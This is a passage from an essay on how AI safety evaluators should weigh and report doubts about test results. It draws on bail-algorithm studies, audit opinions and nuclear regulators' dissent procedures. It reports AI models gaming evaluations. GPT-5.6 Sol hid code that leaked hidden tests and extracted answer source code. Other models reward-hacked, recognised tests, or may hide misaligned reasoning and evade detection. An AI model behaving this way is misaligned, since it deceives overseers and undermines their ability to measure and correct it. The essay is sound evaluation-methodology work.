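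*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations, including 12 per cent of those for release and 54 per cent of those for detention.

A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it ranks defendants wrongly, or because she accepts the ranking but wants to release more or fewer people. To separate skill from preference, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at her release rate. This was difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. The researchers could estimate it because the city assigned judges to cases almost at random. Without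 that random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had tossed a coin to decide whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

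The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to come from how they used facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An evaluator who starts to doubt a model in the week after an incident at another company might ask whether the incident caused the doubt.

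A recommendation can also influence people apart from any information it contains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks this is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because a judge can point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends. A committee that receives a "below threshold" finding may respond the same way, so its willingness to release a model is not independent evidence that the finding was right.

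### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluation

The designers of the bail algorithm and the hiring test chose what to include by checking which facts predicted outcomes in past cases. Experts set the 70 per cent line in the biology test without such a check, because there is no record of models that scored 69 and 71 and the harm that followed. An evaluator who doubts the line is therefore an expert disagreeing with earlier experts, who knew less about this model but also had less reason to want a particular answer. The research on formulas gives her little reason to think the line is accurate, so the case for holding to it depends more on consistency and resistance to pressure.

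The research is more relevant to whether she should trust her own doubts. Bail judges hear hundreds of cases, and the courts record within months whether a released defendant came back, yet most judges did worse than the algorithm. An evaluator may see a dozen models in a year. If she clears one that could help a poisoner, there may be no poisoning, or there may be one that nobody connects with the model. If the company holds the model back, she will never learn whether it was dangerous. People in these conditions learn very little from experience about when to trust themselves.

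It is also hard to identify the evaluators who resemble the better judges. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge and still found their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to rely on. A company with five evaluators and ten releases has far too little data to identify its better evaluators from outcomes. It could give evaluators test cases with known answers, such as models deliberately trained to underperform, but a good record on those might not carry over to real cases.

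But an AI evaluator usually knows far more about her case than a bail judge does. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. An evaluator may spend weeks reading what a model did. Some people who depart from guidelines have good reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because of their greater expertise.

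### Doubts about AI tests

Coding benchmarks offer an unusually well-documented case of people doubting a test and then checking it. SWE-bench Pro gives a model problems from real software projects and runs hidden tests on the changes it writes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of an older benchmark that had become contaminated. Frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit.

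The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task repeatedly and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30 per cent. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count would include any faulty tasks that the filter missed.

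Some of the faults make models look worse than they are. An overly strict test rejects correct solutions, and a vague or misleading prompt makes it unclear what the hidden test requires. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes and the model looks better than it is. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other. Someone who knew only that 30 per cent of the tasks were broken could not tell whether a particular model was better or worse than its score.

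Because of that uncertainty, a doubt about faulty tasks only partly resembles the broken leg. Others can check the fault, but its effect is unclear until somebody re-marks the answers. The biology evaluator seems better placed, because she knows that the guide was too strict on 20 answers. But she read only the answers marked wrong, so she could find only mistakes that had lowered the score. The answers marked right may include lucky guesses or repairs that wouldn't work. A second biologist should mark a mixture of both without knowing how the guide had scored them.

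An independent auditor had similar doubts about SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a review of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, sometimes because a test required the exact class names the original programmers had used. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers about the problem and got no reply. OpenAI's reviewers later found many of the same kinds of fault, so the doubt was well founded, but it led to no change in the benchmark.

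Leaked answers are closer to the broken-leg case, in which a specific fact justifies departing from the rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks. An evaluator can see this copying in a transcript and measure its effect by blocking access to the source. The blog Hyrax (2026) reports second-hand that when the coding-tool company Cursor did this with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

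A leak of test answers makes a model look more able than it is. On a test of dangerous abilities, it would give an evaluator reason to doubt an alarm, unless the model could look up the same answers for a real user. It would give no reason to doubt a clearance. On a test of good behaviour, the evaluator would have reason to doubt a clearance, because a model that has learned the expected answers may look safer than it is.

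When a model recognises a test, as GPT-5.5 seemed to do in about half of Apollo Research's samples, the evaluator can't infer from this what the model would do if it thought nobody was testing it, because it might have given the same answers anyway. This differs from the professor's broken leg, which lets the sociologist predict what the professor will do tonight. Recognition is also too common to handle as an exception, so the protocol should include a way to deal with it, such as comparing samples with and without signs of recognition or making the test harder to tell from ordinary use.

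A general doubt that evaluators did not get a model's best performance is weak, because almost any model would do better with more time and better prompts. The doubt becomes specific when someone gets a better result, as the AI Security Institute did by raising the computing budget in its cyberattack exercise. If the biology evaluator found a new way of prompting that raised the model's score by 10 points on the 180 practice questions, the committee would have good reason to think the 65 per cent was too low.

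### What a doubt is worth

A doubt that is usually wrong can still justify holding a model back. Suppose a protocol clears 200 models, and 10 of them are over the danger threshold. An evaluator doubts 8 of those 10 and 38 of the 190 safe ones, so 8 of her 46 doubts, or 17 per cent, are right.

Suppose that needlessly delaying a safe model does one unit of harm and that a miss, releasing a model over the threshold, does 20. If the company releases all 46 doubted models, the 8 misses do 160 units of harm. If it holds all of them, it delays 38 safe models, which does 38 units. Delaying the 8 dangerous ones does no harm, since they ought to wait. If a miss is only twice as bad as a delay, the 8 misses do 16 units of harm, and ignoring her does less harm than holding the models.

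The company could also run an extra test on each doubted model before deciding. If the test always gives the right answer and costs 0.2 units, 46 tests cost 9.2 units and prevent both the misses and the needless delays.

| What the company does with the 46 doubted models | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release them all | 160 | 16 |
| Hold them all | 38 | 38 |
| Run the decisive test on each | 9.2 | 9.2 |

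The general rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the threshold, *D* the cost of a needless delay and *M* the cost of a miss. Holding the model wastes a delay only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Releasing it costs *p* × *M*. Holding is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, and rearranging this gives the break-even point:

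hold the model when *p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*)

If a miss is as bad as 20 delays, the break-even probability is 1/21, or a little under 5 per cent. If a miss is only as bad as 2 delays, it is 1/3. The evaluator's estimate of 17 per cent lies between the two, so it should stop a release in the first case but not in the second.

High stakes can be a reason to move the threshold rather than to act on any doubt. In this example, an average cleared model has a 5 per cent chance of being over the threshold before anyone has doubted it, which is already slightly above the break-even point. The formula then implies that holding all 200 models, with an expected loss of 190 units, is better than releasing them all, with an expected loss of 200. If so, the company should move the threshold whether or not an evaluator has doubts.

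Her doubts are useful because they pick out the models more likely to be over the threshold. A model she doubts has a 17 per cent chance of being over it, compared with about 1 per cent (2 in 154) for a model she doesn't doubt. Holding only the 46 she doubts leads to a loss of 38 units, plus 40 for the two dangerous models she failed to notice, for a total of 78. If she had doubted 46 models at random, the expected loss would be about 198, almost as bad as releasing everything, so high stakes don't make random doubts useful.

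The extra test has to be very reliable when misses are costly. If it caught only 6 of the 8 dangerous models, the two misses would cost 40 units and bring the total, including the tests, to 49.2, which is worse than holding all 46 models. If a miss costs 2 units, the same test brings the total to 13.2 and is still the best choice. If a decisive test costs so little and a miss costs 20, the company would do even better to run it on all 200 models for 40 units. That would also catch the two dangerous models the evaluator didn't suspect, and the test would then belong in the protocol.

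In practice nobody knows *p* this precisely, but the calculation shows who should supply which number. The evaluator has evidence about *p*. Neither she nor a product manager has special authority over how much worse a miss is than a delay. The company bears most of the harm from a delay, while people outside it may bear most of the harm from a miss, so a company that counted only its own losses could easily choose a ratio of 2 where the public would want 20. It makes sense for the committee to write down the ratio before launch week, for the same reasons it fixes a threshold in advance.

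The biology case is easy by this reasoning. Asking a second biologist to re-mark a few dozen answers might take a day or two, and that delay does little harm compared with a missed danger or a postponed launch. The committee can ask before deciding how much to trust the first evaluator.

### Letting judgement only add caution

One way to limit overrides is to let people hold back a model that the protocol clears, but not clear a model that the protocol flags. OpenAI's framework does not have this limit, because the Safety Advisory Group may decide that a model has not crossed a threshold even when the model's score suggests that it has.

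A one-way rule, which lets private doubts change the outcome only towards caution, is attractive because launch pressure mostly pushes towards release. A team that wants to ship can always find something wrong with a test that flagged its model, and as the SWE-bench Pro audit showed, it will sometimes be right. Under a one-way rule, those objections cannot clear the model on launch day, but a worried evaluator can still act. A verdict of "cannot rule out" has a similar effect because it lets an unresolved doubt count towards caution.

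The break-even formula already favours caution when a miss is much worse than a delay. If a miss is as bad as 20 delays, the company should hold a cleared model once the chance of danger passes 5 per cent, but release a flagged one only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the model is safe. A one-way rule therefore changes the outcome only when somebody is that sure. If people who feel 95 per cent sure are often wrong, as the override studies suggest they may be, the rule may give up little.

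Suppose the protocol flags another 30 models, of which 6 are harmless. Under the one-way rule, the company loses 6 units to needless delays. An evaluator with the power to release flagged models might correctly release all 6, but if she also released one of the 24 dangerous ones, the company would save 6 units and lose 20. If releasing a dangerous model loses the company only 2 units, the same decisions would leave it 4 units better off. The one-way rule therefore suits tests for weapons much better than, say, tests for rude or unhelpful answers.

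The greater harm may come from how people behave once they can depart from the protocol only toward caution. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm in certain situations with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, and nearly all of those recommendations were harsher. No rule required that, but an officer has more to fear from releasing someone who commits a crime than from detaining someone who would not have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. The extra caution may have protected the judges from criticism, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

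An evaluator under a one-way rule could drift the same way, because nobody would learn that a delay was needless, so nobody would blame her for it. If she doubted 100 of the 190 safe models instead of 38, and still caught only 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, the burden of acting on her doubts would rise from 38 units to 100. The committee would also learn less from each doubt, because only 7 per cent would be right. A company could discourage unfounded doubts by asking her to give a probability and a reason with each one, and by recording how often the follow-up tests agree with her.

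If the people who set thresholds expect evaluators to add caution later, they may set them higher than they otherwise would. The protocol would then clear more dangerous models and depend on someone noticing them.

A rule that lets an evaluator's doubts make a result only more cautious still needs a way to correct false alarms. A ban on all reassuring corrections would have kept METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, which counted successes that came from reward hacking. It is better to write a check for reward hacking into the protocol beforehand and apply it to every model, whichever way it moves the score. If nobody foresaw the fault, the company can revise the test, have someone outside the launch team approve the change, and rerun the test on the flagged model. It should also rerun the revised test on models it cleared earlier, since a marking guide that was wrong about one model was probably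 wrong about others. This takes longer than an override, which is a drawback for a company with a safe model and an announced launch date.

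## How evaluators write doubt into a report

The committee in the biology case can weigh the evaluator's doubt only if she makes clear how much of the result it affects. Financial auditors face the same problem when something is wrong with a company's accounts, and they handle it by choosing one of four standard opinions. ISA 705, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, gives the rules for departing from the ordinary, favourable opinion.

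### The four audit opinions

An auditor gives an unmodified opinion when she has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts contain no material error, meaning one that could influence the decisions of people who rely on them. Otherwise, her next step depends on whether she found an error or only failed to get the evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive or confined to one part of the accounts. A pervasive problem is, roughly, one that spreads through the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

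Suppose a retailer overstates the stock in one warehouse. The auditor can give a qualified opinion, meaning she finds the accounts fair except for that stock. She can give the same kind of opinion if a flood destroyed the warehouse's records and she can't tell whether the figure is right. If the retailer leaves out its largest subsidiary, most of the totals will be wrong, and she gives an adverse opinion, meaning she finds the accounts are not fair. If she can check neither the stock nor the money customers owe, and these make up most of the company's assets, she disclaims, giving no opinion.

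Under ISA 705, the auditor must use the type of opinion as a heading and explain her reasons directly below it, including the size of an error if she can calculate it. An auditor who can't carry out a planned check may still give an unmodified opinion if other checks give her enough evidence.

No rule obliges AI evaluators to use these forms, but they transfer fairly well.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Closest equivalent in an AI evaluation |
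|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | She has enough evidence and found no material error | The tests worked and support the stated conclusion |
| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence is material but confined to one part | The conclusion stands except for a named fault |
| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | The evidence shows that the developer's claim is wrong |
| Disclaimer | The gap in the evidence could be material and pervasive | The test can't support a conclusion either way |

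A fault in an AI test is material if it could change the committee's decision. A five-point error matters a great deal when a model scores 65 against a threshold of 70, but hardly at all when it scores 20.

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles an unmodified audit opinion. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement and estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. Its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much harder to write.

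### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published that report on 26 June. It had run Sol on its usual set of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

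METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

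These figures do not measure how long a model can keep running, as eWeek pointed out in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

Each treatment of the attempts rests on an assumption about what Sol would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have failed those tasks, which is probably too harsh, since a model may take a shortcut on a problem it could have solved. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so that choice isn't neutral either. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

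METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. An auditor would call this a disclaimer of opinion on the time horizon.

A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have had the protocol's correctly calculated result and thought Sol unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. The reader would not have known that scoring the same attempts another way gave a result 24 times as long, or that Sol cheated so often, which matters for a model that companies may leave to work unsupervised.

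Adding the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours would not have solved the problem, because most of the doubt was about whether to count cheating as failure. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that remains after that decision, so it excludes both of the other estimates.

METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

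An auditor may also replace a failed check with other evidence, but METR's substitutes were weaker than the test they replaced. The benchmark scores came from the company under evaluation. The trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, but a test is meant to find out whether this one is typical. The conclusion may well be right, and METR was open about its basis, but the report should leave a reader less confident in it than in the similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was based on a usable measurement. METR also cautioned against treating its report as formal oversight, partly because its contract let OpenAI block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

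METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught the incidents and shared them. It also said that if later models misbehave much less, it could become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. By saying this in June, METR made it harder for anyone, including itself, to later treat a drop in misbehaviour as simply good news.

### Agreeing with a conclusion while disputing the case for it

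METR also reviews reports that developers write about their own models. Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

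METR reviewed both reports, as well as the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026. For each main claim, it assessed whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. It graded the issues it found as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, while a critical one makes METR disagree with that conclusion. This resembles the auditor's distinction between confined and pervasive problems. METR found no critical issues in any of the three.

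METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It mainly disputed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought misaligned reasoning might be almost instinctive and never appear in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Penalising a model during training for what it writes there can make this more likely.

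METR asked about this kind of training, and Anthropic at first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

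The disagreement over Opus 4.6 was sharper. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it marked itself "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers, partly because Opus 4.6 may recognise artificial test scenarios. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. On METR's own tasks, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it used different software and a different method of detecting cheating for each model. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limits of what the model could do on its own.

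Anthropic gave some of its answers privately. For instance, it told METR that the tests of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

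Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR then published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers refer to the first (METR, 2026). Publishing both is good practice, because a review of the corrected version alone would make the original look better than it was and hide most of what the reviewers had achieved.

In May, METR was more critical of the section on automated research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence presented inadequate to show this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. METR agreed because of its own test results and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research.

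None of the four audit opinions quite fits METR's position. METR gave something like an unmodified opinion on the conclusion and something close to an adverse one on the argument for it, so a reader who learned only that METR "agreed" would miss its criticism of the argument. METR could also cite months of uneventful public use because Anthropic had already released the model, so that evidence doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it decided to release.

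These external reviews are not automatic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, could request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Staff who gave the opposite answer

METR's complaint about the upper limits of Opus 4.6 was largely about a staff survey. Anthropic's safety policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out with automated tests, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cutoff scores. In the model's system card, the public document describing its tests, Anthropic said it now relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of employees. It had also used an internal survey for its previous model, Opus 4.5, according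 to that model's system card.

Sixteen employees answered the survey for Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven chose the lowest answer, that this was unlikely (a chance below 50 per cent). Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

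Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen the lowest answer. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded in the system card that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, though some thought sufficiently powerful tools would make this possible.

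Even the revised count was wrong. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question a second time. The company was confident that this person had been "clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

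Anthropic had a legitimate reason to follow up with the five, because people misread survey questions. But it followed up only with the people whose answers suggested danger. If five of sixteen had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other eleven might have too, perhaps by thinking it was harder to meet than it was. The biology evaluator made a similar mistake, in the opposite direction, when she read only the answers marked wrong.

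The follow-up may also have pressured the five to change their minds. METR raised this in its first review of Opus 4.6, when it knew little about how the conversations had gone. After Anthropic shared summaries, METR found no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but noted that it had seen only the summaries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an outside AI risk researcher whose comment thezvi reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had a similar worry, pointing to the initial count of 11 out of 16 and the potential for groupthink.

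The survey would have been weak evidence even without a follow-up. A respondent who thought there was a 49 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as one who thought there was no chance. Staff could also read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether a higher safety level applied, and the questions in the key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 per cent. Anthropic could also have asked all sixteen respondents its follow-up questions and reported the first and final answers side by side in its conclusion.

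### "Cannot rule out" as a verdict

A developer can also act on a doubt before resolving it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stricter security and stronger barriers against misuse. The company's policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. It applied the protections as a precaution, announcing that it could not clearly rule out this possibility as it had for every earlier model.

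This verdict shifts the burden of proof. A weak test leads to caution if a developer adds protections unless tests show that a model is safe, but it favours release with fewer protections if the developer adds them only once tests show that the model is dangerous. The developer can also release the model with the protections while it continues to investigate, so the precaution may be much less burdensome than holding the model back.

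OpenAI used the same form in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so the doubt had consequences before any launch. An evaluator who thought the August evidence too thin for a firm finding could have signed that statement honestly and changed her view when the September results came in.

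In 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but warned that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A model that crosses the threshold needs Level 3 security and a written case that the developer has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already had that security, and Anthropic wrote a sabotage report to avoid depending on a difficult judgement about the model's abilities. Anthropic therefore did what the threshold would have required without finding that the model had crossed it. The value of this precaution depended on the quality of the report, in which METR found several significant weaknesses.

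Anthropic was also unsure whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial with experts, the model helped participants slightly less than its predecessor had, and it still made critical errors that led to unworkable procedures. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, while acknowledging "a substantial degree of uncertainty". This doubt did not change the level of protection.

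"Cannot rule out" can describe a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, and a committee weighing the harm of a delay against the harm of a miss needs to know which. The phrase will also become less informative as models outgrow the tests, because evaluators will soon be unable to rule out much for any leading model. Evaluators can reduce both problems by giving a rough probability and naming the result that would settle the question.

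### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological abilities in system cards and similar documents. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies in drafting it. The standard is voluntary and covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a bad test.

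Several of its criteria concern doubt. A developer should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the score is. If people marked the answers, it should report how far they agreed. It should also state what conditions would falsify its conclusions and whether it registered them beforehand. Another criterion covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, which would help a reader judge whether staff had time to reconsider them despite pressure to launch.

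The last criterion is whether the report describes "any notable disagreements over results interpretation". The biology evaluator's reservation would belong in that description. If an evaluator's company has adopted the standard, she can ask for her disagreement to appear without arguing that such disagreements should be public, though she may still have to argue that hers is notable. In other professions, much of this kind of disagreement goes into internal files.

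*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Seven of the criteria, including the one on falsification, were met by none of the three. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the comparison shows what developers did unprompted.

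One case they describe shows how much an unexplained limit can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which a model must pick out every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to tell the two apart. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but a reader would also have needed to know that it might hide a difference between the models.

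*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval and state the evaluation's limitations and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

Confidence intervals are a sensible minimum, but they only account for chance in which questions were in the test. They would not reflect an overly strict marking guide in the biology test, just as METR's interval for Sol did not reflect the choice about cheating. An evaluator with that kind of doubt has to describe it in words and, where she can, calculate how much it could change the result.

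### One result in three versions

The biology test can show how much depends on the wording. As a bare score, the result takes one sentence:

> The model scored 65 per cent, below the indicative threshold of 70 per cent.

This is true, but a committee that reads nothing else would have no reason to ask for a second marking.

A qualified conclusion keeps the score and names the fault:

> The model answered 195 of 300 questions correctly, or 65 per cent, below the indicative threshold of 70 per cent. The margin of error is between 5 and 12 points, so the threshold may lie inside it. One evaluator read the wrong answers after she knew the score and found 20 that identified the fault correctly but proposed a repair that is not in the marking guide. She thinks most of these repairs would work. No second biologist has checked them. If 15 or more are right, the score reaches the threshold. Except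 for the possible effect of these 20 answers, we conclude that the model scored below the threshold. We draw no conclusion about whether it would help a novice in a laboratory.

The evaluator could also disclaim:

> The model scored 65 per cent under the marking guide, below the indicative threshold of 70 per cent. We do not consider the score reliable enough to show which side of the threshold the model falls on, because the guide rejected 20 answers that may be right and nobody has checked whether it also accepted wrong ones. We therefore draw no conclusion from this test, and the committee should not treat the score as evidence that the model is safe.

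The choice between the last two depends on how far she thinks the fault extends. If she trusts the guide apart from the missing repairs, the problem affects only 20 answers and she should qualify. If she suspects that the people who wrote it misunderstood the laboratory work, any of the 300 marks could be wrong, and a disclaimer is more honest. She would need a reason for that suspicion, because a company could use the same words to dismiss a test that had flagged its model.

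An auditor would look for other evidence before settling for a qualification or a disclaimer. Here a second biologist could mark a mixture of accepted and rejected answers in a day or two, and the evaluator should say in the report that this check would let her remove either one.

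## Formal dissent procedures in nuclear regulation, spaceflight, auditing and drug review

The biology evaluator can write her reservation into the report and name the check that would settle it, but so far nobody has to reply. If the committee ignores the 20 rejected answers, her careful wording helps only investigators who might read the file later. Some professions have tried to prevent this with procedures that give a dissenter a form to fill in, a person who must respond and sometimes a deadline. In all the procedures described below, someone other than the dissenter makes the final decision.

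### Objecting to a draft nuclear document

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Before a manager signs an important document, each person on a list of staff records whether they agree, or concur, with the draft. Employees who disagree can use the non-concurrence process described in NRC (2020) if they wrote the draft, contributed to it, reviewed it or are on the list. Other employees can ask a manager to let them use it, but contractors can't.

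The employee normally has to talk to her supervisor first. If that doesn't settle the matter, she tells him and the document's signer that she intends to object, and then has about five business days to submit Form 757. On the form she gives her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and her proposed alternatives. She also marks whether she wants a written evaluation and whether managers should consider publishing the form. If she doesn't ask for an evaluation, nobody has to give her written reasons, but her supervisor must still read the form and discuss it with the signer, and a senior manager must sign to confirm that he considered it.

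If she does ask, her supervisor adds his comments, and a senior manager, normally one level above the signer, takes responsibility for the answer. The manager appoints a coordinator, who agrees a summary of the issues with her so that the agency answers the objection she made. The coordinator then records what changed in the draft and why, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Everyone on the list receives the package again and may withdraw an earlier agreement. In the biology case, colleagues who had already signed would have to receive the note about the 20 answers before the report went out.

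The signer normally has to wait until the senior manager has approved the evaluation before signing the document. If the document can't wait, the signer must first consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. The NRC sets no time limit. The schedule depends on the document's due date, though managers should move that date when an objection needs more time, and they must not hold the employee responsible for the delay. She cannot appeal against the answer, and she must still do her share of the work on a document she opposes. Once the agency has issued the document, she can raise the same objection in a separate programme.

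An employee who wants less trouble can ask to be taken off the list. Her supervisor must then tell the signer about any disagreement behind the request, but the employee files no form and receives no answer. This resembles the biology evaluator's option of refusing to sign and has the same weakness.

### Challenging a settled position

The Differing Professional Opinion programme lets employees and contractors dispute positions that the agency has already adopted in a signed document (NRC, 2023). On Form 680 the submitter summarises the position she disputes, explains her own view, says what might happen if the agency doesn't adopt it, and rates the issue high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity. She can also propose members for the panel that will review her case. A manager can submit the form for her if she wants to keep her name from the others involved, but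 the programme does not accept fully anonymous submissions.

| Stage | Who acts | Target (business days) |
|---|---|---|
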